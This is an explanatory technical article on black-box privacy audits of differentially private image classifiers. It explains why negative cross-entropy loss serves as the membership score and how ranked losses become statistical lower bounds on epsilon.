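# Negative cross-entropy loss as the score in black-box privacy audits of image classifiers

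## What is a privacy audit, and what does the score do in it?

A privacy audit measures how much a trained machine-learning model reveals about the examples in its training data. The models discussed here are image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return a probability for each label on a fixed list ("frog", "truck" and so on). The auditor puts some test images, known as canaries, into the training data, leaves others out, and then uses the trained model to guess which ones were included. If the guesses beat chance by enough, the model is leaking information about its training data. A statistical calculation turns the success rate into a number that the auditor can compare with the privacy guarantee claimed for the training procedure.

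To guess which canaries were in the training set, the auditor ranks them by a score, a number computed from the model for each canary. A higher score suggests that the canary was in the training set. An auditor who can only query the final classifier usually uses the negative cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the canary's label. A canary whose label gets probability 0.9 scores −0.11, and one whose label gets 0.05 scores −3.0.

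### The guarantee under test

The guarantee is differential privacy, a property of a randomised procedure, in this case the whole training run. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them has a single extra example. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair (in either order) and every set S of possible outcomes,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

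An outcome might be that the model gives this photograph its label with probability above 0.9. The inequality limits how much more likely that outcome can become because the photograph was in the training set. The parameter δ is a small allowance for rare failures of this limit, and trainers usually set it below one over the number of training examples. For CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with 50,000 training images in ten classes, a typical choice is 10⁻⁵.

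The strength of the guarantee depends mainly on ε, whose scale is easy to misread because it is an exponent. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 3,000 at ε = 8. Suppose an attacker starts with even odds on whether a photograph was in the training set. Ignoring δ, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, so the attacker's guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% for ε = 1 and 99.97% for ε = 8. Similarly, an attacker who wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand can catch at most 2.7 members in a thousand at ε = 1. At ε = 8 the bound is above 100%, so it places no limit on how many members this attacker can catch.

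*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu et al., 2026), a guide for practitioners, describes ε ≤ 1 as strong protection and ε ≤ 10 as reasonable, and treats the guarantee on its own as vacuous above 10. These tiers assume that each person contributes at most one example. Trainers accept the higher values because stronger privacy lowers accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji et al., 2026) cites a best private accuracy on CIFAR-10 of about 60% at ε ≈ 1. Passing 80% took ε ≈ 8, and training without privacy exceeds 99%. Much private image classification therefore uses values of ε at which the formal guarantee, read literally, allows an attack that is almost certain to succeed.

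### How training earns the guarantee

Stochastic gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly taking a small batch of examples, computing the gradient of the loss (the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest), and moving the weights the opposite way. DP-SGD, the standard private version, changes each step to limit the influence of any single example.

The trainer first draws the batch by admitting each of the n training examples independently with a small probability q. For every example in the batch the trainer computes a separate gradient and clips it: if its length exceeds a threshold C, the trainer shrinks it to length C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and a gradient of length 0.3 stays as it is. The trainer then averages the clipped gradients over the expected batch size qn, adds random Gaussian noise to every coordinate,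 and updates the weights w with learning rate η:

w_t = w_{t−1} − η · [ (1/qn) · Σ clip(g_i) + noise ], where the noise has standard deviation σC/(qn).

Clipping limits how much one example can change the average, and the noise is large enough relative to that limit to obscure whether the example was included. Random sampling also helps because any given example is left out of most steps. Privacy accounting combines the privacy loss from all the steps into a proved upper bound for the whole run, the theoretical ε.

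### Why a proof needs an experiment beside it

An audit produces a lower bound on the true ε, called the empirical ε, which complements the theoretical upper bound. The auditor calculates it from how well they can tell members of the training set from non-members.

One reason to run an audit is to find out whether the privacy proof is tight. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that the accounting for DP-SGD covers the worst possible pair of datasets and an attacker who sees every intermediate state of the model, and ignores some of the randomness in training, such as the random starting weights. A developer who trains on ordinary photographs and releases only the final classifier might therefore leak far less than the theoretical ε allows. If an audit's estimate of ε comes close to the theoretical value, there is little room to tighten the proof.

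The other purpose is to catch faulty code, and audits have a good record of doing so. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, examined a published training method called Backpropagation Clipping, whose paper reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, at a theoretical ε of only 0.21. The auditors took one digit from the test set, gave it a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in the corner, and trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without it. They guessed "member" whenever a model's loss on that digit fell below 2.64. This happened for 4,922 of the models trained on the digit and 174 of the others. Those counts imply ε > 2.79 with near certainty, more than ten times the claimed upper limit, so either the proof or the code had to be wrong. The error was in the code, which divided the maximum influence of one example by the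 batch size twice. With batches of 4,096, this made the noise thousands of times too small.

Such errors are common. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, inspected the internals of 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations, including miscalculated limits on one person's influence and private data leaking into parts of the program that should not depend on it. They criticize audits that see only outputs because a failed test shows that something in the pipeline is wrong but not where. Sometimes the code does what its author intended, but the accounting describes a different algorithm. Many implementations shuffle the data and go through it in fixed batches, while the accounting assumes the independent random sampling described above. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, the true ε can then be up to four times the reported one.

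A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. Tramèr and colleagues used a mislabelled digit to show that a method broke its privacy guarantee. They note that a failure with that digit would not have confirmed the guarantee, which also covered every other digit they could have planted.

### From many training runs to one

The MNIST audit was a multi-run audit, in which the auditor fixes one canary, trains many models with it and many without it, and compares the canary's score across the two groups. This matches the definition of differential privacy, since the two training sets differ in exactly one example. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) uses the same loop for its black-box experiments, recording the canary's loss after each run. Multi-run audits require a lot of computation. Tramèr and colleagues trained more than 250,000 models, which took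 50 hours on eight GPUs even though MNIST networks are tiny. They note that 1,000 models would have been enough to refute ε = 0.21 at 99% confidence, but even a few hundred runs is infeasible for a large network.

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses many canaries in a single training run instead of many training runs.

1. The auditor picks m canaries and flips a fair coin for each. Heads puts the canary into the training set and tails leaves it out. The remaining n − m training examples always go in, and the auditor makes no guesses about them.
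2. The trainer runs the training procedure once on the resulting dataset and hands over the model.
3. The auditor computes a score for every canary, whether it went in or not.
4. The auditor sorts the canaries by score, guesses "in" for the k₊ highest and "out" for the k₋ lowest, and abstains on everything between.
5. The auditor compares the guesses with the coins and counts the correct ones. A theorem converts the count into a lower bound on ε at a stated confidence, normally 95%.

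A canary can be an ordinary test image or one with a deliberately wrong label. Steinke and colleagues tried both kinds and reported whichever gave the higher bound.

An example with six canaries, k₊ = k₋ = 2, and made-up losses shows how the audit works. The score is the loss with its sign reversed.

| Canary | Coin | Loss | Score | Guess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | in | 0.2 | −0.2 | in | right |
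| Frog | in | 0.5 | −0.5 | in | right |
| Deer | out | 0.9 | −0.9 | abstain | |
| Truck | in | 1.1 | −1.1 | abstain | |
| Bird | in | 2.4 | −2.4 | out | wrong |
| Cat | out | 3.0 | −3.0 | out | right |

Three of the four guesses are right. With k₊ = k₋ = 3 the auditor would also have had to guess on the deer and the truck and would have got both wrong, ending at three out of six, no better than chance. Abstention helps because scores in the middle of the ranking carry little information, so forced guesses there lower the overall accuracy. But making fewer guesses also leaves more room for luck. Someone guessing at random gets at least three out of four right 31% of the time, so this toy audit would support no positive bound. Real audits use hundreds or thousands of canaries.

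The two designs use the score differently. In a multi-run audit, the auditor compares scores for the same canary between models trained with it and models trained without it, so a picture that is hard for every model doesn't bias the comparison. In a one-run audit, the auditor compares scores for different pictures, such as a ship and a cat, from the same model. If the cat is harder to classify, its low score may have nothing to do with whether the coin flip put it in the training set.

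Separate training runs are also independent trials, whereas the m scores in a one-run audit all come from the same model. Other researchers had already attacked many examples per run to save money, but they had to assume independence without proof. Steinke and colleagues' main theoretical result is that, as long as δ is small, flipping m coins for one run is essentially as good as having m independent runs. They concede that their method gives looser bounds in exchange for less computation.

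*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later one-run design by Mahloujifar and co-workers that keeps the score but changes the auditor's task. The canaries are paired at random so that each pair has one member and one non-member, and the auditor has to identify the member. The auditor picks the canary with the higher score, and guesses only on the pairs whose scores differ most.

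### What the auditor can see and what the auditor can insert

The scores an auditor can use depend on the auditor's access. Modi and colleagues observe that researchers use "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently, and they instead classify access along two axes. The first is what the auditor observes, which is either the model's state throughout training or only the final model. The second is what the auditor controls. An auditor working in input space can plant images, which the trainer processes like any others. An auditor working in gradient space sets the canary's gradient directly, and that gradient need not correspond to any image.

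An auditor's access to the model and its power to insert images or gradients into training are independent, so "white-box" can describe auditors with different powers. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, a white-box auditor sees every training step but may be restricted to planting images. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) gives the white-box auditor full access to weights and gradients and lets it inject arbitrary gradients at each update. Other work covers auditors who inject gradients but see only the final model. The black-box audit that matters for the loss score is the most restricted combination, in which the auditor can only plant images and see the final model.

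That combination is also the most realistic for a published classifier. Modi and colleagues note that a trainer who computes the gradients in-house and publishes no checkpoints denies stronger auditors the access they need. The usual exception is federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model together and participants see intermediate states. The theoretical ε always accounts for the strongest auditor, however, so a black-box auditor measures a weaker attack than the one the proof covers.

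An auditor who sees every step has a much more direct score than the loss. For canary x, Steinke and colleagues use

score(x) = Σ_t ⟨ w_{t−1} − w_t , clip(∇loss(w_{t−1}, x)) ⟩,

the sum over all steps of the inner product between the model's update and the canary's own clipped gradient. An inner product measures how far two vectors point the same way. By the update rule above, w_{t−1} − w_t is proportional to the sum of the batch's clipped gradients plus noise. If the canary was in the batch, its gradient is one of the terms in that sum, and its inner product with itself is positive. If it was absent, the score picks up only noise and whatever overlap the canary has with other examples.

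The arithmetic is simplest for a gradient canary. Steinke and colleagues use Dirac canaries, which are gradients that are zero everywhere except at one randomly chosen coordinate, different for each canary. If such a gradient has length C, and we ignore the common factor η/(qn) and the other examples, each step that includes the canary adds C² to its score, and every step adds noise with standard deviation σC². Over T steps, a member's score gains about qTC² on average, while the total noise has standard deviation σC²√T. The separation is therefore q√T/σ standard deviations, or about 1.6 with q = 0.1, σ = 2 and T = 1,000 (numbers chosen only for illustration). A single step would not be enough to detect the canary, but the sum over a thousand steps distinguishes members from non-members fairly well. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) also sums the projections over the whole run for its canary score,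 then divides by √T so that the noise does not grow with the number of steps.

The black-box auditor has none of these intermediate terms. The loss score is

score(x) = −loss(w_T, x),

where w_T is the final model. It takes a single query per canary, and it can register the canary's effect only so far as that effect survives to the end of training and shows up in the probability of one label.

### Why any score is allowed

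These two formulas have little in common, but the same theorem gives a bound on ε with either one. Steinke and colleagues call the choice of score function "arbitrary". It can be arbitrary because of a basic property of differential privacy called post-processing. If the output of M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, then so does anything computed from that output.

In the one-run audit, the coins determine the training set, and the auditor scores the examples using the trained model, then ranks the scores to guess the coins. The guesses therefore depend on the coins only through the model. If training is differentially private, the guesses are also a differentially private function of the coins, which limits how often they can be right. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most about 73%, whatever formula produced the scores.

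The choice of score affects how strong the bound is, but not whether it is valid. If an auditor ranked the canaries by their number of blue pixels, about half the guesses would be right and the audit would return an empirical ε at or near zero, which is still a valid lower bound. A better score brings the number of correct guesses closer to the limit set by the true ε, and only luck can push it above that limit. The 95% confidence level accounts for that luck by ensuring that the procedure reports a value above the true ε in at most 5% of audits. This holds for any score, so an auditor can use the loss, or try an untested idea, without first proving that it is a good score.

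The audit is valid only if the score depends on the coins solely through the trained model. Ponomareva and colleagues state the general rule as computation "without re-accessing the original private data". An auditor can easily break this condition by accident, for example by fitting a small classifier that predicts membership from the model's outputs, training it on the canaries' true coins, and then scoring the same canaries with it. Rescaling the losses of members and non-members separately also breaks it. In the extreme case, the score is the coin itself. Every guess would then be right, and 1,000 right guesses would yield an empirical ε of about 5.8 even for a model that ignored its training data.

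The auditor may also use any information that is independent of the coin flips, such as the images, their labels, and extra models trained on other data. Those models may even train on some of the canaries, as long as fresh coin flips decide which ones.

An auditor also needs to choose the test using separate outputs from those in the final count, because the stated confidence no longer holds if the same outputs are used for tuning and measurement. Tramèr and colleagues ran preliminary experiments to pick their digit and their loss threshold of 2.64, then discarded those models and trained new ones for the measurement. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026), which covers published network data, likewise has the auditor fix the test first and then draw a new set of outputs to evaluate it.

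## Why is negative cross-entropy loss the natural score?

An audit is valid with any score, but it is useful only if the score tends to be higher for members. Image classifiers are trained to lower the cross-entropy loss on their training images, so the negative of that loss is an obvious candidate. Boglioni and colleagues call it "one natural choice" of score for black-box audits.

In its general form, as Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) write it in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, the loss on an image is −Σ y_i log p_i. Here p_i is the probability that the model gives to class i, and y_i is 1 for the image's label and 0 for every other class. All terms but one vanish, which leaves

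loss = −log p,

where p is the probability given to the label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.61. The loss is zero when the model puts all its probability on the label, and it has no upper limit. Halving p always adds 0.69, whether p falls from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.02 to 0.01. "The label" means whatever label the auditor attached to the canary, even a deliberately wrong one.

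### Training lowers the loss on members

Each training step adjusts the model to lower the loss on the images in the batch. The loss on images outside the training set falls only indirectly, through what the model learns about ships or cats in general. A trained model therefore usually has a lower average loss on its training images than on new images from the same source. The difference is the generalization error, and a model with a large one is overfitted.

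In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) turned this difference into an attack. The first membership attack on machine-learning models, by Reza Shokri and co-workers, needed hundreds of reference models, which are extra models trained on similar data. Yeom and colleagues used a single query to compute the loss on the example, and guessed "member" if it was below the model's average training loss, which developers often publish. Half of their test examples were members, so random guessing would have given a precision (the share of "member" guesses that are right) of 0.5.

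| Dataset | Precision, loss threshold | Precision, Shokri and co-workers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.505 | 0.517 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.694 | 0.72–0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | above 0.99 |

Both attacks found more than 99% of the members. On CIFAR-10, the loss threshold had a precision of 0.694, which at that recall implies that it also flagged about 44% of the non-members. *Revisiting Membership Inference* (2020) describes the loss attack as simpler than its predecessor and usually more effective. Here the loss threshold was simpler, but its precision was slightly lower.

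Yeom and colleagues also proved a direct link between overfitting and this kind of attack. They measured success by the membership advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. If the loss never exceeds some constant B, an attacker who guesses "non-member" with probability loss/B has an advantage equal to the generalization error divided by B. For example, if the loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, a model that scores 100% on its training images and 90% on new ones gives the attacker an advantage of 0.10. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it makes a similar link plausible for cross-entropy.

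The loss score also takes about as little computation as a score can. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) grades attacks by the number of extra models, the complexity of the decision rule and the number of queries per example. Its example of an attack that needs little computation is the loss threshold, which uses no extra model and one query.

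A model can leak membership without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues constructed a dishonest training algorithm that uses secret keys to derive extra examples from each training image and trains on those too. Anyone who holds the keys can query the derived examples and tell almost perfectly which images were in the training set, while the model behaves almost normally on ordinary inputs. An auditor who looked only at the loss on the original images could miss this leak completely, because the loss score reflects only leakage that changes the probability of the canary's own label.

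### The best possible test

Members tend to have lower loss, but that doesn't make the loss the best use of the model. For that there is a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The auditor has to choose between two hypotheses about a canary z, "in" and "out", after seeing the final weights w. The likelihood ratio compares how probable those weights are under each hypothesis:

p(w | z in) / p(w | z out).

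By the lemma, no test identifies more members at a given false positive rate than one that guesses "in" whenever this ratio is above a threshold. Differential privacy limits the same ratio, capping its logarithm at ε when δ = 0.

Nobody can compute the ratio for a real network, since that would require the probability that training ends at exactly these weights. In *White-box vs Black-box*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) assumed that training produces weights w with probability proportional to exp(−total training loss/T), which reduces the rest of the derivation to algebra. T is a temperature, not the number of training steps. A low T concentrates the probability on the weights with the lowest loss, and a high T spreads it out.

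1. Let L(w) be the total loss on all the other training examples. If the canary is out, the probability of w is exp(−L(w)/T)/Z_out, where Z_out is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.
2. If the canary is in, its own loss ℓ(w, z) joins the total, and the probability becomes exp(−[L(w) + ℓ(w, z)]/T)/Z_in.
3. Dividing the second expression by the first cancels exp(−L(w)/T). What remains is exp(−ℓ(w, z)/T) · Z_out/Z_in.
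4. The ratio Z_in/Z_out is the average of exp(−ℓ/T) for this canary over all the models that training without it could produce. Writing that average as exp(−τ(z)/T) gives

log likelihood ratio = [τ(z) − ℓ(w, z)] / T.

After the third step, w appears only inside ℓ(w, z), so an attacker who can read every weight does no better than one who sees only the canary's loss, provided that both know τ(z). Sablayrolles and colleagues concluded that white-box access brings no benefit under their assumption. The term τ(z) is roughly the expected loss on this image for a model that wasn't trained on it, with lower losses weighted more heavily.

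### What the raw loss leaves out

The loss score keeps ℓ(w, z) and drops τ(z). To see the effect, suppose that T = 1 and that training without a given image produces one of two models with equal probability.

| | Ship | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the two models trained without the image | 0.5 and 1.5 | 2.5 and 4.0 |
| τ(z) | 0.88 | 2.99 |
| Loss on the audited model | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Log likelihood ratio | 0.68 | 0.99 |
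| Probability of membership, starting from even odds | 66% | 73% |

The cat is more likely to be a member than the ship because its loss is further below the loss it would get from a model that wasn't trained on it. Ranking by raw loss, however, puts the ship first by a wide margin.

In a multi-run audit, τ(z) is a constant, so dropping it changes nothing. In a one-run audit, it varies across canaries, and dropping it makes the audit worse. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) attributes the weakness of a single loss threshold to the confusion of easy non-members with members. Sablayrolles and colleagues observed that a high loss is a fairly good sign of a non-member, while a low loss could come from either group.

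It is less clear how much accuracy an audit loses by leaving out τ(z). Sablayrolles and colleagues trained a small network on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images and guessed membership with 77.1% accuracy from the raw loss. Estimating τ(z) for each image from 30 reference models raised that only to 77.6%, because the estimates clustered tightly around one value and subtracting them changed little. Their table also shows the loss outperforming earlier attacks, with 69.4% for Yeom and colleagues and 73.9% for Shokri and colleagues. However, Yeom and colleagues reported 69.4% as precision. Their attack found nearly all members, so that precision corresponds to an accuracy of about 78%, and the two loss thresholds performed about equally.

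Sablayrolles and colleagues got a somewhat different result with a simpler model, a logistic regression that separated trucks from boats. With 400 images, they reached 57.0% accuracy by approximating the whole likelihood ratio from the weights, against 54.4% for the raw loss. Their approximation takes the inner product between the example's gradient and the difference between the audited weights and the weights of a model trained on separate data. It is close to the white-box score that sums inner products over training steps.

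On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, the raw loss predicted membership more accurately than a rule that guessed "member" whenever the classification was right. For a ResNet-101 trained without data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images), the loss was 90.4% accurate and the rule was 76.3% accurate. With the strongest augmentation, these accuracies fell to 68.0% and 65.4%. The advantage of the loss therefore depends heavily on how closely the model has fitted its training images.

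### Where DP-SGD departs from the formula

The classifiers in those experiments had no privacy protection. For DP-SGD, the exp(−loss/T) assumption is at best an approximation, and each feature of the algorithm affects how well the assumption holds in a different way.

The added noise is the feature that best fits the formula. Langevin dynamics, a training method for which the formula does hold in the limit of very small steps, also adds Gaussian noise to each update. The noise therefore acts as temperature, and adding more raises T and brings the log likelihood ratio closer to zero, as a privacy mechanism should.

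Gradient clipping breaks the derivation's assumption that each example contributes the full gradient of its loss to the weight update, because an example whose gradient norm exceeds the threshold contributes less. For a linear model with one output, clipping is equivalent to training on a different loss that grows more slowly for large errors, and that loss could replace ℓ in the derivation. For a deep network, there is generally no loss whose gradient equals the clipped one.

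The number of steps also matters, because the formula describes where the weights settle after a run long enough that the starting point has no influence. Trainers usually stop well before that, since every DP-SGD step weakens the privacy guarantee. The final weights may still depend on where training began and on how recently the canary was in a batch.

Finally, a neural network's loss has many separate minima, and a training run ends near one of them. If the weights follow the formula within that region, the derivation still works, but τ(z) depends on the region as well as the image. Sablayrolles and colleagues had a related problem and could not use their weight-based approximation on neural networks, because two networks that compute the same function can have very different weights.

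DP-SGD also weakens the practical argument for the loss, since it shrinks the gap between training and test performance. Khalil and colleagues trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and measured attacks by AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Without DP-SGD, the network had 99.97% training accuracy, 87.91% test accuracy and an attack AUC of 60.3%. With DP-SGD, both accuracies were about 59.5% and the AUC was 50.0%, no better than chance. Their attacks used loss and entropy on ordinary training images. An auditor can plant more unusual canaries, but the result suggests that the loss on typical images reveals very little about membership once training is private.

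### Do the parameters reveal more than the loss?

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reject the assumption even for ordinary SGD. Langevin dynamics uses vanishing steps and carefully scaled noise, whereas real training takes large steps and gets its randomness from the choice of batches. They derive a different distribution for the final weights, assuming training has settled near a minimum where the loss is roughly quadratic.

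Near the minimum, the loss is shaped like a valley, with steep walls in some directions and a nearly flat floor in others. If the weights followed exp(−loss/T), they would wander far along the floor and only a little way up the walls, and any two positions with equal loss would be equally likely. But batch noise is strongest in the steep directions. When the steps are small, the extra noise roughly cancels the steepness, and the weights spread about equally in all directions. Their probability then depends mainly on their distance from the minimum. The loss does not determine this distance, because a long move along the floor barely raises the loss.

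The best test under this distribution checks whether the final weights lie closer to the loss minimum for the training set with the canary or without it. This requires the weights, the gradients and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Suri and colleagues turned this test into a score called the Inverse Hessian Attack. They compared it with the raw loss and with LiRA, a likelihood-ratio attack that uses reference models to adjust for each example's difficulty. Each cell below gives the AUC, then the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

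| Score | Purchase-100 (shopping records) | MNIST (odd or even digit) | FashionMNIST (clothing images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.531, 0.97% | 0.500, 0.97% | 0.507, 1.00% |
| LiRA | 0.644, 4.70% | 0.568, 2.77% | 0.578, 2.98% |
| Inverse Hessian Attack | 0.703, 13.69% | 0.542, 2.61% | 0.594, 4.06% |

On both image sets, the raw loss was no better than chance. The white-box score was clearly the best on shopping records, but on images it was slightly ahead of LiRA in one case and slightly behind in the other. LiRA needs only the target model's outputs, so the image results are stronger evidence for the value of τ(z) than for the value of seeing the weights.

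Suri and colleagues also checked whether their white-box score did well only because it uses the identity of every other training record. On a smaller version of the shopping data, they gave a loss-based attack the same knowledge and 100 reference models per target. It reached an AUC of 0.737, against 0.791 for the white-box score, so access to the weights did seem to help on that data.

Other results limit what one can conclude for image classifiers. The FashionMNIST network had only six hidden neurons, because computing the Hessian of a large network takes too much computation. With a four-layer network on the shopping data, the white-box attack had an AUC of 0.691, which rose to 0.768 after one numerical constant was retuned, while LiRA had 0.843. The white-box AUC also fell from 0.791 to 0.733 when the attacker knew 90% of the other records instead of all of them. This is a problem for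 a one-run audit, in which the guesses may depend on the coins only through the model. The auditor could use the examples that always go in, but not the coins of the other canaries. Suri and colleagues say it "remains unclear" how far their optimal test exceeds the best black-box attack.

Their objection should also be weaker for DP-SGD than for the plain SGD they studied, because DP-SGD adds noise of equal strength in every direction. With such noise and small steps, the same equation for the spread of the weights gives a wide spread in directions where the loss is flat and a narrow one where it is steep, as exp(−loss/T) predicts. So where the added noise outweighs the batch noise, that formula may be more accurate than it is for plain SGD. Clipping and short training runs are still reasons to doubt it, and that part of the dispute is unresolved.

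Later researchers have mostly started from the 2019 result. Khalil and colleagues study only black-box attacks, partly because these can be as good as white-box ones. Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, call the 2019 assumptions mild and extend the result to data with a network structure.

### Other numbers from the same output

If a classifier returns a probability for every class, the auditor can use several scores other than the loss. One is the confidence, which is the largest probability, on the assumption that models are more confident on their training images. Entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i, measures how spread out the probabilities are, and a low value suggests membership. The margin is the true label's probability minus the largest probability among the other classes. The logit is the log odds of the true label, log(p/(1−p)),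 where p is that label's probability. None of these scores is available if the auditor sees only the predicted label.

Four invented canaries, scored by a three-class model, show how the choices differ. The fourth is a cat picture that the auditor labelled "truck".

| Canary's label | P(cat), P(dog), P(truck) | Loss | Logit | Margin | Confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.11 | 2.20 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
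| Dog | 0.55, 0.45, 0.00 | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Dog | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.92 | −0.41 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.09 |
| Truck (wrong) | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 4.61 | −4.60 | −0.96 | 0.97 | 0.15 |

Confidence and entropy rank the mislabelled canary as the likeliest member, although the model shows no sign of having learned its label. Neither statistic uses the label, so they can't show whether a model has memorised a wrong one, which makes them poor choices for an audit with mislabelled canaries. The margin does use the label, but it reverses the order of the two dogs because it also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. With only two classes, it would rank examples in the same order as the loss.

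The logit ranks all four canaries exactly as the negative loss does because log p, p and log(p/(1−p)) all increase strictly as p goes from 0 to 1. A one-run auditor who sorts canaries and guesses on the top k₊ and bottom k₋ therefore makes the same guesses with any of these three scores and reports the same empirical ε. The choice also doesn't matter when the auditor compares a single canary with a threshold. In the MNIST audit of the faulty training method, the rule "loss below 2.64" is the same as "label probability above 0.071". Lassila and colleagues used the same reasoning to show that their attack, BASE, is equivalent at a particular setting to an earlier one called RMIA, though BASE needs far fewer queries.

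The three scores are no longer equivalent when an auditor does arithmetic on them. In the one-run design that pairs a member with a non-member, the auditor guesses only on the pairs whose two scores differ most. Switching between the three scores never changes which canary the auditor picks within a pair, but it can change which pairs the auditor guesses on.

| Label probabilities in the pair | Difference in loss | Difference in p | Difference in logit |
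|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 and 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.62 |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| 0.02 and 0.002 | 2.30 | 0.02 | 2.32 |

An auditor allowed one guess would choose the last pair using the loss, the middle pair using the probability and the first pair using the logit. Scale also matters for attacks such as LiRA, which assumes that its transformed scores are roughly Gaussian, as Lassila and colleagues note.

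Rounding is a smaller complication. In 32-bit arithmetic, label probabilities within about 0.00000003 of 1 round to exactly 1, so canaries with slightly different probabilities in that range get the same score. An auditor can avoid most of these ties by computing the logit from the network's raw outputs, before it converts them to probabilities. Classifiers trained with strong privacy seldom produce probabilities this close to 1, so the problem should rarely affect them.

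## How do ranked losses become a lower bound on ε?

The auditor applies a guessing rule to the canaries' losses, counts the right and wrong guesses, and finds the largest ε that those counts rule out at a chosen confidence level, usually 95%. Multi-run audits can treat results from separately trained models as independent. One-run audits need a different calculation because their canaries share a model.

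### Error rates in a multi-run audit

In a multi-run audit, the auditor guesses "member" whenever the canary's loss falls below a threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of models trained without the canary for which the auditor guesses "member", and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of models trained with the canary for which the auditor does not.

The definition of differential privacy limits both rates. The outcome "loss below the threshold" has probability 1 − FNR with the canary and FPR without it, so 1 − FNR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. The opposite outcome gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · FNR + δ. Solving each for ε yields two lower bounds:

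ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR) and ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR).

Both bounds hold, so the auditor keeps the larger. The left one is large when the attack almost never flags a non-member, and the right one is large when the attack almost never misses a member.

These formulas use the true error rates, but the auditor has only error counts from a limited number of models. Most audits therefore replace each rate with its Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest true rate at which an error count as low as the observed one would still have at least a 2.5% probability under the binomial distribution. Each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence.

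Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without, and the threshold correctly flags 300 members and wrongly flags 50 non-members. The raw rates, FPR = 5% and FNR = 70%, give an estimate of ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.79 for ε. Replacing them with their Clopper–Pearson upper bounds, 6.5% and 72.8%, gives a certified lower bound on ε of 1.43.

The correction also limits the ε that an audit can certify. Even if the attack made no errors on those 2,000 models, the upper bound on each error rate would be 0.37%, so the audit could certify at most ε = 5.6. In the MNIST audit that exposed the faulty training method, the ratio of the two counts gives a raw estimate of 3.3. The published bound is lower, at 2.79, because the auditors required near certainty.

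### Converting through Gaussian differential privacy

The direct formula uses a single threshold and ignores how well the two groups of models can be told apart at other thresholds. Many recent audits get larger bounds by assuming a shape for the whole trade-off curve, which gives the lowest possible FNR at each FPR. They usually assume the shape given by Gaussian differential privacy. A training procedure satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with parameter μ if detecting the canary is at least as hard as telling whether one random draw came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or mean μ, both with standard deviation 1.

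With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and upper bounds in place of the two rates, the audit gives

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR).

The auditor then converts μ into ε by solving

δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

In the example above, the rates of 6.5% and 72.8% give μ ≥ 0.90, which corresponds to ε ≥ 3.9 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The direct formula gives only ε ≥ 1.43 for the same 2,000 models. The Gaussian bound is higher because it extrapolates from one moderate threshold to very low false positive rates, where the ratios between the two groups are largest but an audit of this size has almost no data.

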